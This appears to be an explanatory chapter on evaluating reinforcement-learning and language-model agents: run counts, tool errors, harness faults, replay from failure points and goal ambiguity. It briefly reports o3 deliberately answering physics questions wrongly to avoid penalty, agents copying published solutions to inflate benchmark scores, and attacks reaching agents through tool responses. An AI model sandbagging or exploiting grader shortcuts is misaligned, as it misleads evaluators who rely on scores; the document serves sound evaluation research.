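Agarwal and colleagues measured how many runs a reliable comparison needs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game, and repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results varied. A reliable comparison using the usual summary, the median score across games, needed about 50 to 100 runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs differed on average by 0.03 from the median from 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's lead of 0.08 over a rival.

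Few laboratories have the computing resources for 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean over all runs and games, which varies less than the median. To show the remaining uncertainty, they redraw the runs at random within each game, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. The middle 95% of the scores from thousands of such redraws form a *bootstrap confidence interval*. Lintunen and Machado report their results this way, with five runs per game.

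Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for combining scores from easy and nearly impossible games, but warn against using it to summarise runs on a single task. In their experiments, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and an interquartile mean would discard those agents. On another small task, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly, and ten runs would miss all such failures 60% of the time. They judge that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few.

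They also distinguish two kinds of interval that look alike on a graph. A confidence interval shows how precisely we know the average, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. A *tolerance interval* estimates the range that contains a given share of the agents an algorithm produces, such as 90%, and it doesn't shrink to zero however many runs are added. An algorithm can therefore produce an agent that fails even when its average is known precisely.

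Tanaka and Mahmood suggest a simpler measure of this variation, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. In their 100-run comparison on five Atari games, these percentiles averaged 11% and 28% of the scale for DQN, and 49% and 63% for Rainbow. The ranges are wide but don't overlap, so a handful of runs would probably have been enough to show that Rainbow was better. Detecting small differences takes many more runs, which is seldom affordable when each run trains a large language model.

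## Language-model agents: sampling, tool errors and harness faults

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that call software tools to edit code, search the web or handle customers' requests. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. When such an agent fails, the possible explanations are the same as for an Atari agent, but noise enters in different places and far more software surrounds the agent.

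### Noise in tokens and in tools

A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, using the softmax described earlier, and usually draws one at random. This sampling is action noise in the strict sense, and training depends on it, because if every attempt at a task came out the same, none would be better than the others and the model would have nothing to learn from.

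Sampling an unlikely token usually does no harm, because many wordings mean the same thing. But a wrong character in a file name can make a tool call fail. The agent can then read what it wrote and try again.

Tools add noise from the environment. A call that fails or times out resembles a sticky action, because the environment doesn't carry out the agent's chosen action. If the call works but returns a truncated or false result, the agent is misinformed about the state, which is observation noise. Choosing tokens greedily removes the sampling noise but not the noise from tools.

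### Why errors need not compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and a single error ruins the task. It then completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects an error. If it notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of completing n steps is

$$\bigl(1 - 0.01\,(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

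| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

The agent makes errors equally often in every row, and about 63% of its 100-step runs contain at least one. An observer who finds an error in a run's record therefore knows little about whether the run succeeded.

The formula is still a simplification, because repairs take time and an agent that misunderstands a tool will probably repeat its mistake, so its errors are not independent. But real agents do recover from failed tool calls. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search 1,634 of the logs, which record what an agent read, wrote and did. On two scientific programming benchmarks, almost every run, including the successful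 ones, contained a failed tool call.

Runs in which the agent fixed an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Some of that difference may come from easier tasks or better models, so it doesn't measure the benefit of recovery alone. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early system for fixing bugs in real software, had already identified failure to recover as a problem. A language model sorted the system's 248 failed runs by cause and attributed 23.4% to the agent's failure to recover from badly formed edits.

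### Do tool errors explain half of all failures?

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list tool errors among the barriers that make agents look less able than they are. They say these errors account for "upwards of 50%" of failed tasks in many evaluations, citing Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard and *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on long software-engineering tasks.

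Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed attempt and choose one cause. Their tool-use category is for agents that used their tools incorrectly, so it doesn't cover failures caused by a broken environment.

| Model | Failed attempts | Put down to tool misuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 541 | 380 | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 643 | 267 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 712 | 280 | 39% |
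| GPT-4o | 789 | 220 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 689 | 121 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 533 | 26 | 5% |

Only GPT-5's share is above half, and the share for all six models together is 33%. About half of Claude Sonnet 4's failures got one of two other labels, for running out of context or getting stuck in a loop. Each attempt got only one label, so an agent that filled its context with failed edits could have been counted in either group. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, so these shares are weak evidence about current agents.

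Kapoor and colleagues looked for faults in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, and found that the agent met at least one in about 40% of failed tasks. But they point out that a log can't show whether the agent would have succeeded without the fault or just failed at the next step. Finding out would require saving the agent and its environment at the moment of failure, correcting the error and letting the run continue, which they lacked the resources to do.

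The two studies show that tool errors are very common. They don't show that these errors caused half of the failures, still less that the environment was to blame. Kirgis and colleagues themselves advise evaluators to compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If 95% of runs in both groups contain a failed call, failed calls explain very little about why some runs fail.

### When a tool error counts against the agent

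When the agent writes a correct call that fails because the test machine lacks a software package, the harness is at fault. The agent is at fault if it misspells an argument that the instructions describe correctly. Whatever the cause of the error, failing to recover counts separately against the agent if it could see that something had gone wrong, had another way to finish and had enough time left.

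If a package is missing and an agent has permission to install software, it can read the error message and install the package, so an agent that repeats the same call until time runs out has a skill gap. If the machine blocks installation and the task needs the package, no policy can succeed, and noise accounts for the whole loss. Some harnesses also hide errors. Kapoor and colleagues found that when a model's provider refused requests because they came too fast, some agent software neither retried nor reported the error. The benchmark then recorded a wrong answer, although the model had no chance to answer.

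A single fault can produce both noise cost and a skill gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best available agent completes 70% of tasks on a working machine and 50% on a faulty one, while the agent under test completes 30% on the faulty one. If the best available agent is close to optimal, about 20 points of the tested agent's 40-point shortfall from 70% are noise cost and the other 20 are skill gap. As with a robot's imprecise motors, the fault should stay in the test only if the agent will encounter it in use.

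Time limits need the same treatment. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent written advice on ten command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The agent succeeded in 49.2% of attempts with a two-hour limit and 39.7% with the benchmark's shorter limits, averaged over 100 versions of the advice. The 9.5-point difference measures speed, which matters only to some users.

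### Faults that lower scores

The best evidence that a fault has hidden an agent's ability comes from repairing the fault and scoring the agent again. Kirgis and colleagues collect several cases. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

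They also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings in a database. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In one task, a programming error made the grader reject correct actions. In others, the answer key required a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed.

The measure was the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts, so agents with variable results score low. An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts at a task passes all five only 33% of the time. Across 13 models, the average was 20.8% with all 50 tasks and 40.0% without the faulty half. The faulty tasks must therefore have averaged about 1.6%, so hardly any agent could pass them reliably.

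Some of the increase was inevitable, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing low-scoring tasks raises any average. But they also checked the tasks by hand and found specific faults. A separate review by Amazon flagged 24 tasks, including 20 that the researchers also found faulty. The language models that helped with the search were less reliable. The researchers judged 12 of the 35 tasks flagged by GPT-5 to be sound.

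If very different agents all fail a task for the same reason, the task is also worth checking. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found three such tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software bugs. In one, all eight agents passed every test, but the benchmark still marked them as failing. In the other two, the tests did not start properly.

### Faults that raise scores

Harness faults can also make an agent look better than it is. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models on τ-Bench with the benchmark's official example-based agent, then found through log analysis that the agent's examples included test tasks. They discarded the results.

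Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such faults in 2,385 attempts from 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only if the test exposed a shortcut or scored wrongly and the result received credit for it. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, this was true of 331 out of 494 successful attempts. Usually the agent had found the paper that the problem came from and copied the solution. Where they had a fair comparison, they calculated the inflation as

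$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, attempts that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest 0.403, a gap of 0.447. In another test, the agent had to work out which variables cause which, but the program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. A method that used the order of the list scored 0.639, against 0.018 without it.

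Across the five cases with a comparison, the gap ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest gap came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission, so the fault lay entirely in the grader. These cases show how large the inflation can be, but not how common it is. The share of misleading attempts ranged from 0% to 67% depending on the benchmark, and for five benchmarks the researchers had picked out suspicious attempts in advance.

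An evaluator who repairs only the faults that made an agent fail will get scores that are too high, so successful runs need the same inspection as failed ones.

### Training with unreliable tools

If an agent will still face tool errors in use, it may benefit from practising with them, as game and robot agents often do. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Act under Noise* with NoisyAgent, a method that updates the model's weights. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on simulated service tasks in which some customers were vague or changed their minds, and some tool calls failed or returned incomplete, misleading or padded results.

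The model made 64 attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. Training started without noise. The researchers made it harsher and more frequent once the model's success rate with noise was within 5 percentage points of its rate without it. Each attempt strengthened or weakened the model's choices in proportion to

$$\hat A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Chen and colleagues put noisy and clean attempts in separate groups. Suppose that 80% of clean attempts succeed and 40% of noisy ones do, in equal numbers. In a combined group, a noisy success would count +0.8 and a noisy failure −1.2. In its own group the success counts +1.2 and the failure −0.8, so the model gets more credit for coping with bad tools and less blame for bad luck.

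Compared with the same training without noise, NoisyAgent raised success rates in noisy tests by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. In clean tests, the gains were 1.3 and 1.8 points. NoisyAgent did better in all twelve clean comparisons, but these involve only two base models, so they aren't twelve independent confirmations. The evidence for improvement under noise is stronger.

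The amount of noise mattered a great deal. The table gives the smaller model's success rates on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

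With noise in every attempt, the model learned almost nothing and did worse than the noise-free version even in the noisy test.

### Learning skills from noisy experience

Other agents improve without any change to their weights. After a task, a language model adds what the agent should learn from it to a store of skills, which the agent consults in later tasks. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, tested three such methods with two models on six benchmarks. They added one of four kinds of noise to the learning phase while keeping the tasks solvable: irrelevant remarks in the instructions, distracting material among the evidence, gaps in the record of what the agent did, or a result attached to the wrong attempt.

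Learning from clean experience raised the average score by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and the model. Learning from noisy experience kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of the overall gain, depending on the type of noise. Gaps in the record did about as much harm as noise in the task, even though the agent had acted and been scored normally.

Yu and colleagues then checked whether learning under a type of noise prepares an agent for the same noise later. They tested one method, ACE, with one model on spreadsheet tasks.

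| Skills learned from | Clean test | Test with instruction noise | Test with evidence noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 79.58% | 83.75% | 82.50% |
| Clean experience | 90.00% | 77.50% | 78.75% |
| Experience with instruction noise | 74.58% | 71.25% | not tested |
| Experience with evidence noise | 74.17% | not tested | 70.00% |

Matching the noise lowered scores by 6.25 points for instructions and 8.75 for evidence. In the noisy tests, the agent did best with no learned skills. The scores are consistent with a test of 80 tasks, in which case the differences are only five and seven tasks. These differences are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with the broader finding that noisy experience makes the learned skills worse.

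The two studies use different learning methods, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. NoisyAgent makes many small weight updates, each based on comparing dozens of attempts at the same task, so one unlucky attempt has little influence. A skill store can turn a single misread episode into a written rule that the agent applies repeatedly. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an agent that had learned from noisy experience misread rows that were already filled in and overwrote the formula for the total, failing a task it would otherwise have passed.

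The amount of noise may matter just as much. In the spreadsheet experiment, noise reached at least 97% of the material ACE learned from, whereas NoisyAgent kept at least half of its attempts clean. When Chen and colleagues put noise in every attempt, their method also did worse than clean training. Neither study varied the learning method while holding the noise constant, so we can't yet say how much each difference contributes.

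### Margins no larger than the luck of one run

Small score differences between methods that improve an agent without changing its weights are often due to chance. Zeng and colleagues studied seven such methods, which change an agent's prompts, skills, memory or surrounding software, and repeated the learning process 1,030 times in all. The score from a single learning run and a single test typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. In nine published papers, the new method's median lead over its strongest rival was 3.4 points, and hardly any of the results were averaged over more than one learning run.

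To detect a lead of that size reliably on Terminal-Bench, researchers would need about 23 learning runs per method. With one run each, they would pick the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

The same luck also affects which changes agents keep while they learn. Most of these methods keep a new prompt or skill if it scores higher than the old one. On Terminal-Bench, a single test run picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Two of the methods appeared to gain 6.9 to 9.0 points during learning, but when Zeng and colleagues retested the results more carefully, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Some of the rejected skills were in fact better. An agent that stops improving may therefore be producing better prompts or skills but rejecting them.

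Gains too large to be luck often came from fitting quirks of the grader. Zeng and colleagues added a single sentence to the original agent's instructions, typically to suit a quirk such as accepting only one answer format. In the median case, that sentence reproduced 90% of the reported gain. After they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Where the grader had been rejecting correct answers over their format, the original agent had been better than its score, and the apparent learning was mostly the removal of a harness fault.

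Zeng and colleagues did not test methods that update weights, so their figures don't apply directly to NoisyAgent. The figures are still relevant to Yu and colleagues' results, because the gains from clean learning there, 2.6 to 6.5 points, are similar in size to this variation. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs over six benchmarks, and noisy learning scored below clean learning in 23 of 24 comparisons, so noise probably does harm learning. It is much less certain exactly how much of the gain remains under noise.

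## A procedure for diagnosing an apparent failure

Noise, the action rule, the reward, the harness and a real lack of skill can all lower a score, and several may do so at once. To separate them, an evaluator can start from the test the agent failed, change one thing at a time, and write down before each change what each possible result would mean. If the noise and the action rule change together, the evaluator can't tell which one changed the score.

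### The order of the tests

Before testing, the evaluator writes down the claim, including whether it concerns this policy or the algorithm that trained it. The claim also determines the test's noise, action rule and time limit, so nobody can choose them later to suit the result.

The next step is to read the logs, because a harness fault makes later scores meaningless. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing explicit criteria for each behaviour, checking the labels against human readers on fresh runs, and making no causal claims without an experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example of how logs can mislead. In a collection of attacks on language-model agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from services it called, but 84.6% of all the tasks they could classify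 delivered the attack that way. The high share among successful attacks therefore does not by itself show that agents are particularly vulnerable to this route.

The evaluator then measures the random floor and a reference score in the same harness and under the same noise. Keshari notes that random play is a lenient standard, and that always pressing the single best button would be stricter. Each remaining test changes one setting, and retraining comes last because it requires the most resources.

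| What changes | Little or no change in the score | Clear change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness faults found in the logs, now repaired | The faults don't explain the failure | The old score was wrong, in whichever direction it moved |
| The player: random actions | No evidence that the agent learned anything useful | If random play scores lower, the agent learned something |
| The player: a human or another agent | No evidence of a skill gap; the test may be too hard for anyone | If the reference scores higher, the agent has a skill gap of at least the difference |
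| The noise: switched off | Noise is not the main problem | Noise hurts this policy, perhaps avoidably |
| The action rule | The rule doesn't explain the failure | One rule conceals something the policy has learned |
| What the score counts: training reward, then intended outcome | If both are low, a badly chosen reward doesn't explain the failure | If only the intended outcome is low, the reward favoured something else |
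| One action or event, in a replay from just before the error | This change alone can't save the run | The run could still have succeeded from that point |
| Training: the same algorithm, now with the test's noise | The algorithm may be weak, or the task too hard under this noise | If the new agents score higher, the algorithm can cope and the old policy could not |

After each test, the evaluator restores the original settings. Any settings that might interact are also tested together. For example, sticky actions can knock a greedy agent out of a loop, so switching them off might raise the score under the sampled rule and lower it under the greedy one. The evaluator runs enough episodes for each score. Flageat and colleagues, for instance, ran every trained policy 256 times.

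### Replaying from just before the error

The point where a log shows a run going wrong may not be where the agent made the decisive mistake. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one where the agent decided on it. To test a suspected cause, an evaluator can restore the situation just before it, change one thing, and let the same agent continue.

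Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with language-model agents that handled refunds and product recalls for a simulated online shop. They selected 62 runs in which the agent failed reliably and asked 13 models to propose a single replacement action for each. They then restored the shop to its state before that step, executed the new action, and let the original agent finish the task five times. The score of a repair is

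$$\hat\rho = (\text{success rate after the new action}) - (\text{success rate after the original action}).$$

The subtracted term is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. When the researchers restored a run at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a worthless diagnosis would get credit for those successes. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control.

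In one run, the only fault the checker found was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. When the email at step 43 was rewritten, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Making the agent look up an order at step 34 led to three successes, compared with none with the original action, but that difference could be chance because there were so few continuations. One model instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. No continuations succeeded after that change, compared with three of five with the original refund.

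A repair can work without identifying the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed. A failed repair doesn't show that the step it changed was correct, because the run may contain several independent mistakes. For five of the 62 runs, none of the 13 models found a repair that worked.

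Restarting the whole task is a poor substitute for a replay. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 536 failures by teams of language-model agents. Plain reruns reproduced the original failure only 67.97% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, which should remove most of the sampling noise. Starting over, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Many reruns must therefore have failed in some new way, which is weak evidence about the original mistake. Holding the earlier part of the run fixed and intervening once at a suspicious point repaired 20.15%.

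A replay also requires an accurate copy of the situation. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe a simulator that can rewind a run and branch off from any point. It treats all chance as coming from a random seed ω, so that

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega), \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega),$$

where w is the state of the world, m is the agent's memory and a is its action. An exact copy therefore needs the world, the memory and the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Software often omits the last of these. The documentation page *Atari Environments* warns that an ordinary saved state does not restore an identical environment, and the random-number generator is left out unless the user asks for it. Sticky actions may then fall on different frames.

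Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured the effect of this omission. They saved 24 states in a test where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did, because all five had started from the same wrong place in the random sequence. When the researchers restored the correct place, every copy matched the original run. An evaluator should therefore compare copies with the original run, not just with each other.

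How closely a copy must match depends on the question. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. Under the declared settings, 42 matched in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were only in the printed expiry times of login tokens. Ignoring printed output, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 with them. A different expiry time hardly matters to fixed code, but a live agent might react to it.

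Changes left by earlier tasks can also prevent a replay from reproducing an error. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, repeating the recorded actions failed to recreate the error in 15 of 80 cases, often because an earlier task had changed something on the phone.

The evaluator needs the same random numbers to find out what would have happened in one particular run, but fresh ones are enough to estimate how often the agent would recover, provided there are enough continuations. Either way, the answer may apply only to that situation. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes two solutions to a physics puzzle in which a ball must reach a target. Removing a deflector ruined only the first solution, and shrinking another ball ruined only the second. It is therefore worth replaying several failures before generalising about an agent.

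### An invented case

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent trained without sticky actions is rewarded for solving levels of a game, which is also the intended outcome. The logs show no faults. Each agent plays 1,000 levels per test and the human plays 100. The last row is the average of five new agents, trained for as long as the original.

| Test | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Agent, sampled actions, sticky actions on | 30% |
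| Random play, sticky actions on | 8% |
| Human, sticky actions on | 50% |
| Agent, sampled actions, sticky actions off | 45% |
| Agent, greedy actions, sticky actions on | 12% |
| Same algorithm retrained with sticky actions, tested with them on | 48% |

The agent has clearly learned something, since it solves nearly four times as many levels as random play. The human's score suggests a skill gap of about 20 percentage points, but with only 100 levels, the human's true rate could be between about 40% and 60%.

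Switching the noise off raises the agent's score by 15 points. On its own, this could mean that sticky actions make the game harder for any policy or that this policy handles them badly. The retrained agents solve 48% of levels with the noise on, at least as many as the old policy solves with it off. The old policy therefore handles noise badly, since a better one could have avoided the whole 15-point loss.

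When training includes sticky actions, the algorithm produces agents that play about as well as the human. The evaluator could also train five new agents without sticky actions to check that the practice made the difference and that the original agent wasn't just the result of an unlucky run.

Testing only with greedy actions would have been misleading. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human scores 100, the original agent scores 52 with sampled actions and 10 with greedy ones, and the retrained agents score 95. An evaluator who saw only the greedy result would conclude that the agent had learned almost nothing, and might abandon an algorithm that can score almost as high as the human.

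These tests don't show how much noise lowers the best possible score, because nobody has measured that score without noise. They also don't show what the policy does wrong. To investigate that, the evaluator could restore failed levels to the moment before a sticky action and compare continuations with and without that one repeat. If cancelling the repeat rarely helps, the agent was probably already in a bad position.

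### What successes and failures can prove

A single success can prove that an ability exists, but only if luck is an unlikely explanation. If random play solves a level 8% of the time, a random agent has an 81% chance of solving at least one of 20 levels (1 − 0.92²⁰), so one solved level is very weak evidence of ability. If an agent produces a correct ten-digit code, luck is practically ruled out, and the main alternative to ability is that the agent found the answer somewhere, as agents did when they copied published solutions to research problems.

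Failures can only show that an ability is absent under the conditions tried. If an agent fails 100 independent attempts out of 100, its true success rate is probably below 3%, since an agent with a 3% rate would fail all 100 less than 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to the noise, action rule, time limit and instructions used in those attempts.

A policy that scores close to random play may still have some skill. In Heist, Keshari's sampled policy did no better than random play on new levels, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.86 to +0.31 points. Keshari had decided in advance to call a policy equivalent to random play only if the data showed that the difference was within about 0.3 points either way, and they did not.

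Language models may also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues list a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. An incorrect answer given for that reason isn't evidence that the model doesn't know the physics.

If an agent fails with and without noise, under both action rules, and after further training, while a reference agent succeeds in the same harness, then by far the best explanation is that the agent lacks the ability.

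### Separating goals from planning errors

Some ambiguity would remain even if an evaluator could observe an agent in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate an agent's preferences from its mistakes in pursuing them. Their paper is about how machines might infer human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any policy.

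Let a *planner* p be whatever turns a reward function R into a policy, including all the agent's errors and biases. A planner and a reward function explain an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can explain any policy π if it is paired with the planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Suppose a Breakout agent returns 70% of balls. It may be trying to score points and missing 30% of the balls by mistake, trying to lose and hitting 70% by mistake, or planning perfectly to make exactly the movements it makes. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every game, so watching more games can't show which is correct.

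One might reply that we should choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They define a reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), which gives

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

An agent that wants the opposite and plans backwards is almost as simple an explanation as the sensible one, because describing it takes only a few extra instructions. The explanation that the agent wants to do exactly what it does is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of the policy. A realistic account also has to specify the agent's biases, so it is probably longer, although the argument for this is informal. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

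The choice of explanation matters to someone repairing an agent, because an agent with the wrong goal needs different training from one with too little skill. This differs from the physics comparison in the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, in which two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful in practice.

Apparent failures are easier to diagnose in trained agents than in people, because we know the reward that trained the agents. We can measure a skill gap on that reward without deciding what the agent's goal is. In the invented case, the original policy's solve rate is 18 percentage points lower than the retrained agents', whatever its goal is. Uncertainty about the goal affects only how we explain the gap.

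Experiments can rule out some explanations. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. For one agent, the type of floor (grass or sand) always indicated the correct arm during training. When the floor indicated the correct arm, both agents found the reward about 99% of the time. When the researchers placed the reward independently of the floor, the agent trained with the floor cue found it about half the time, while the other found it in 99.6% of trials.

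The obvious conclusion is that the first agent follows the floor, but it could also want the reward and lose the ability to reach it whenever the floor doesn't match. To reject that second explanation, we have to assume that an agent able to walk down one arm of a maze can also walk down the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for assumptions like this, about goals or planning, that we can't get from observation alone. It is usually reasonable to assume that skill carries over between nearly identical situations, and that an agent doesn't systematically do the opposite of what it intends.

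Brief retraining can also help distinguish a misgeneralised goal from a lack of skill, but only if we assume that existing skill speeds up learning.

### When the excuses have to stop

If an evaluator keeps inventing tests until the agent passes one, no failure can count against the agent, because the evaluator can blame the noise, then the action rule, the reward, the harness and the training. If an unskilled agent has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

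The remedy is to choose the tests, the number of episodes and the stopping rule in advance. For the invented game, the evaluator might have planned to conclude that the algorithm can't learn the game with this amount of training if three conditions were met: a human solves half the levels, neither action rule beats random play by at least 5 percentage points, and none of five retrained agents does either. Success with more training wouldn't contradict that conclusion, though it could overturn a broader one.

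Keshari wrote such a plan before re-analysing the ProcGen agents, and disclosed that the first results were already known. A looser test would have put the greedy policies in Bigfish and Bossfight above random play, but the planned test left both undecided. Pakhomov and Nijkamp decided, before looking at any outcomes, to rank the routes by which attacks reached agents only if at least three categories remained. Only two did, so they did not rank them.

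Evaluators should check successes as strictly as failures. Suppose an agent correctly solves 50 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails five correct answers and wrongly passes five incorrect ones. The errors cancel, so the score is 50. An evaluator who checks only the failures will wrongly raise the score to 55.

An excuse for a failure should also be testable. If sticky actions are to blame for a low score, other agents should score just as low under sticky actions, even after training with them. In the invented example, the retrained agents solved 48% of levels, so sticky actions don't excuse the original policy's low score.
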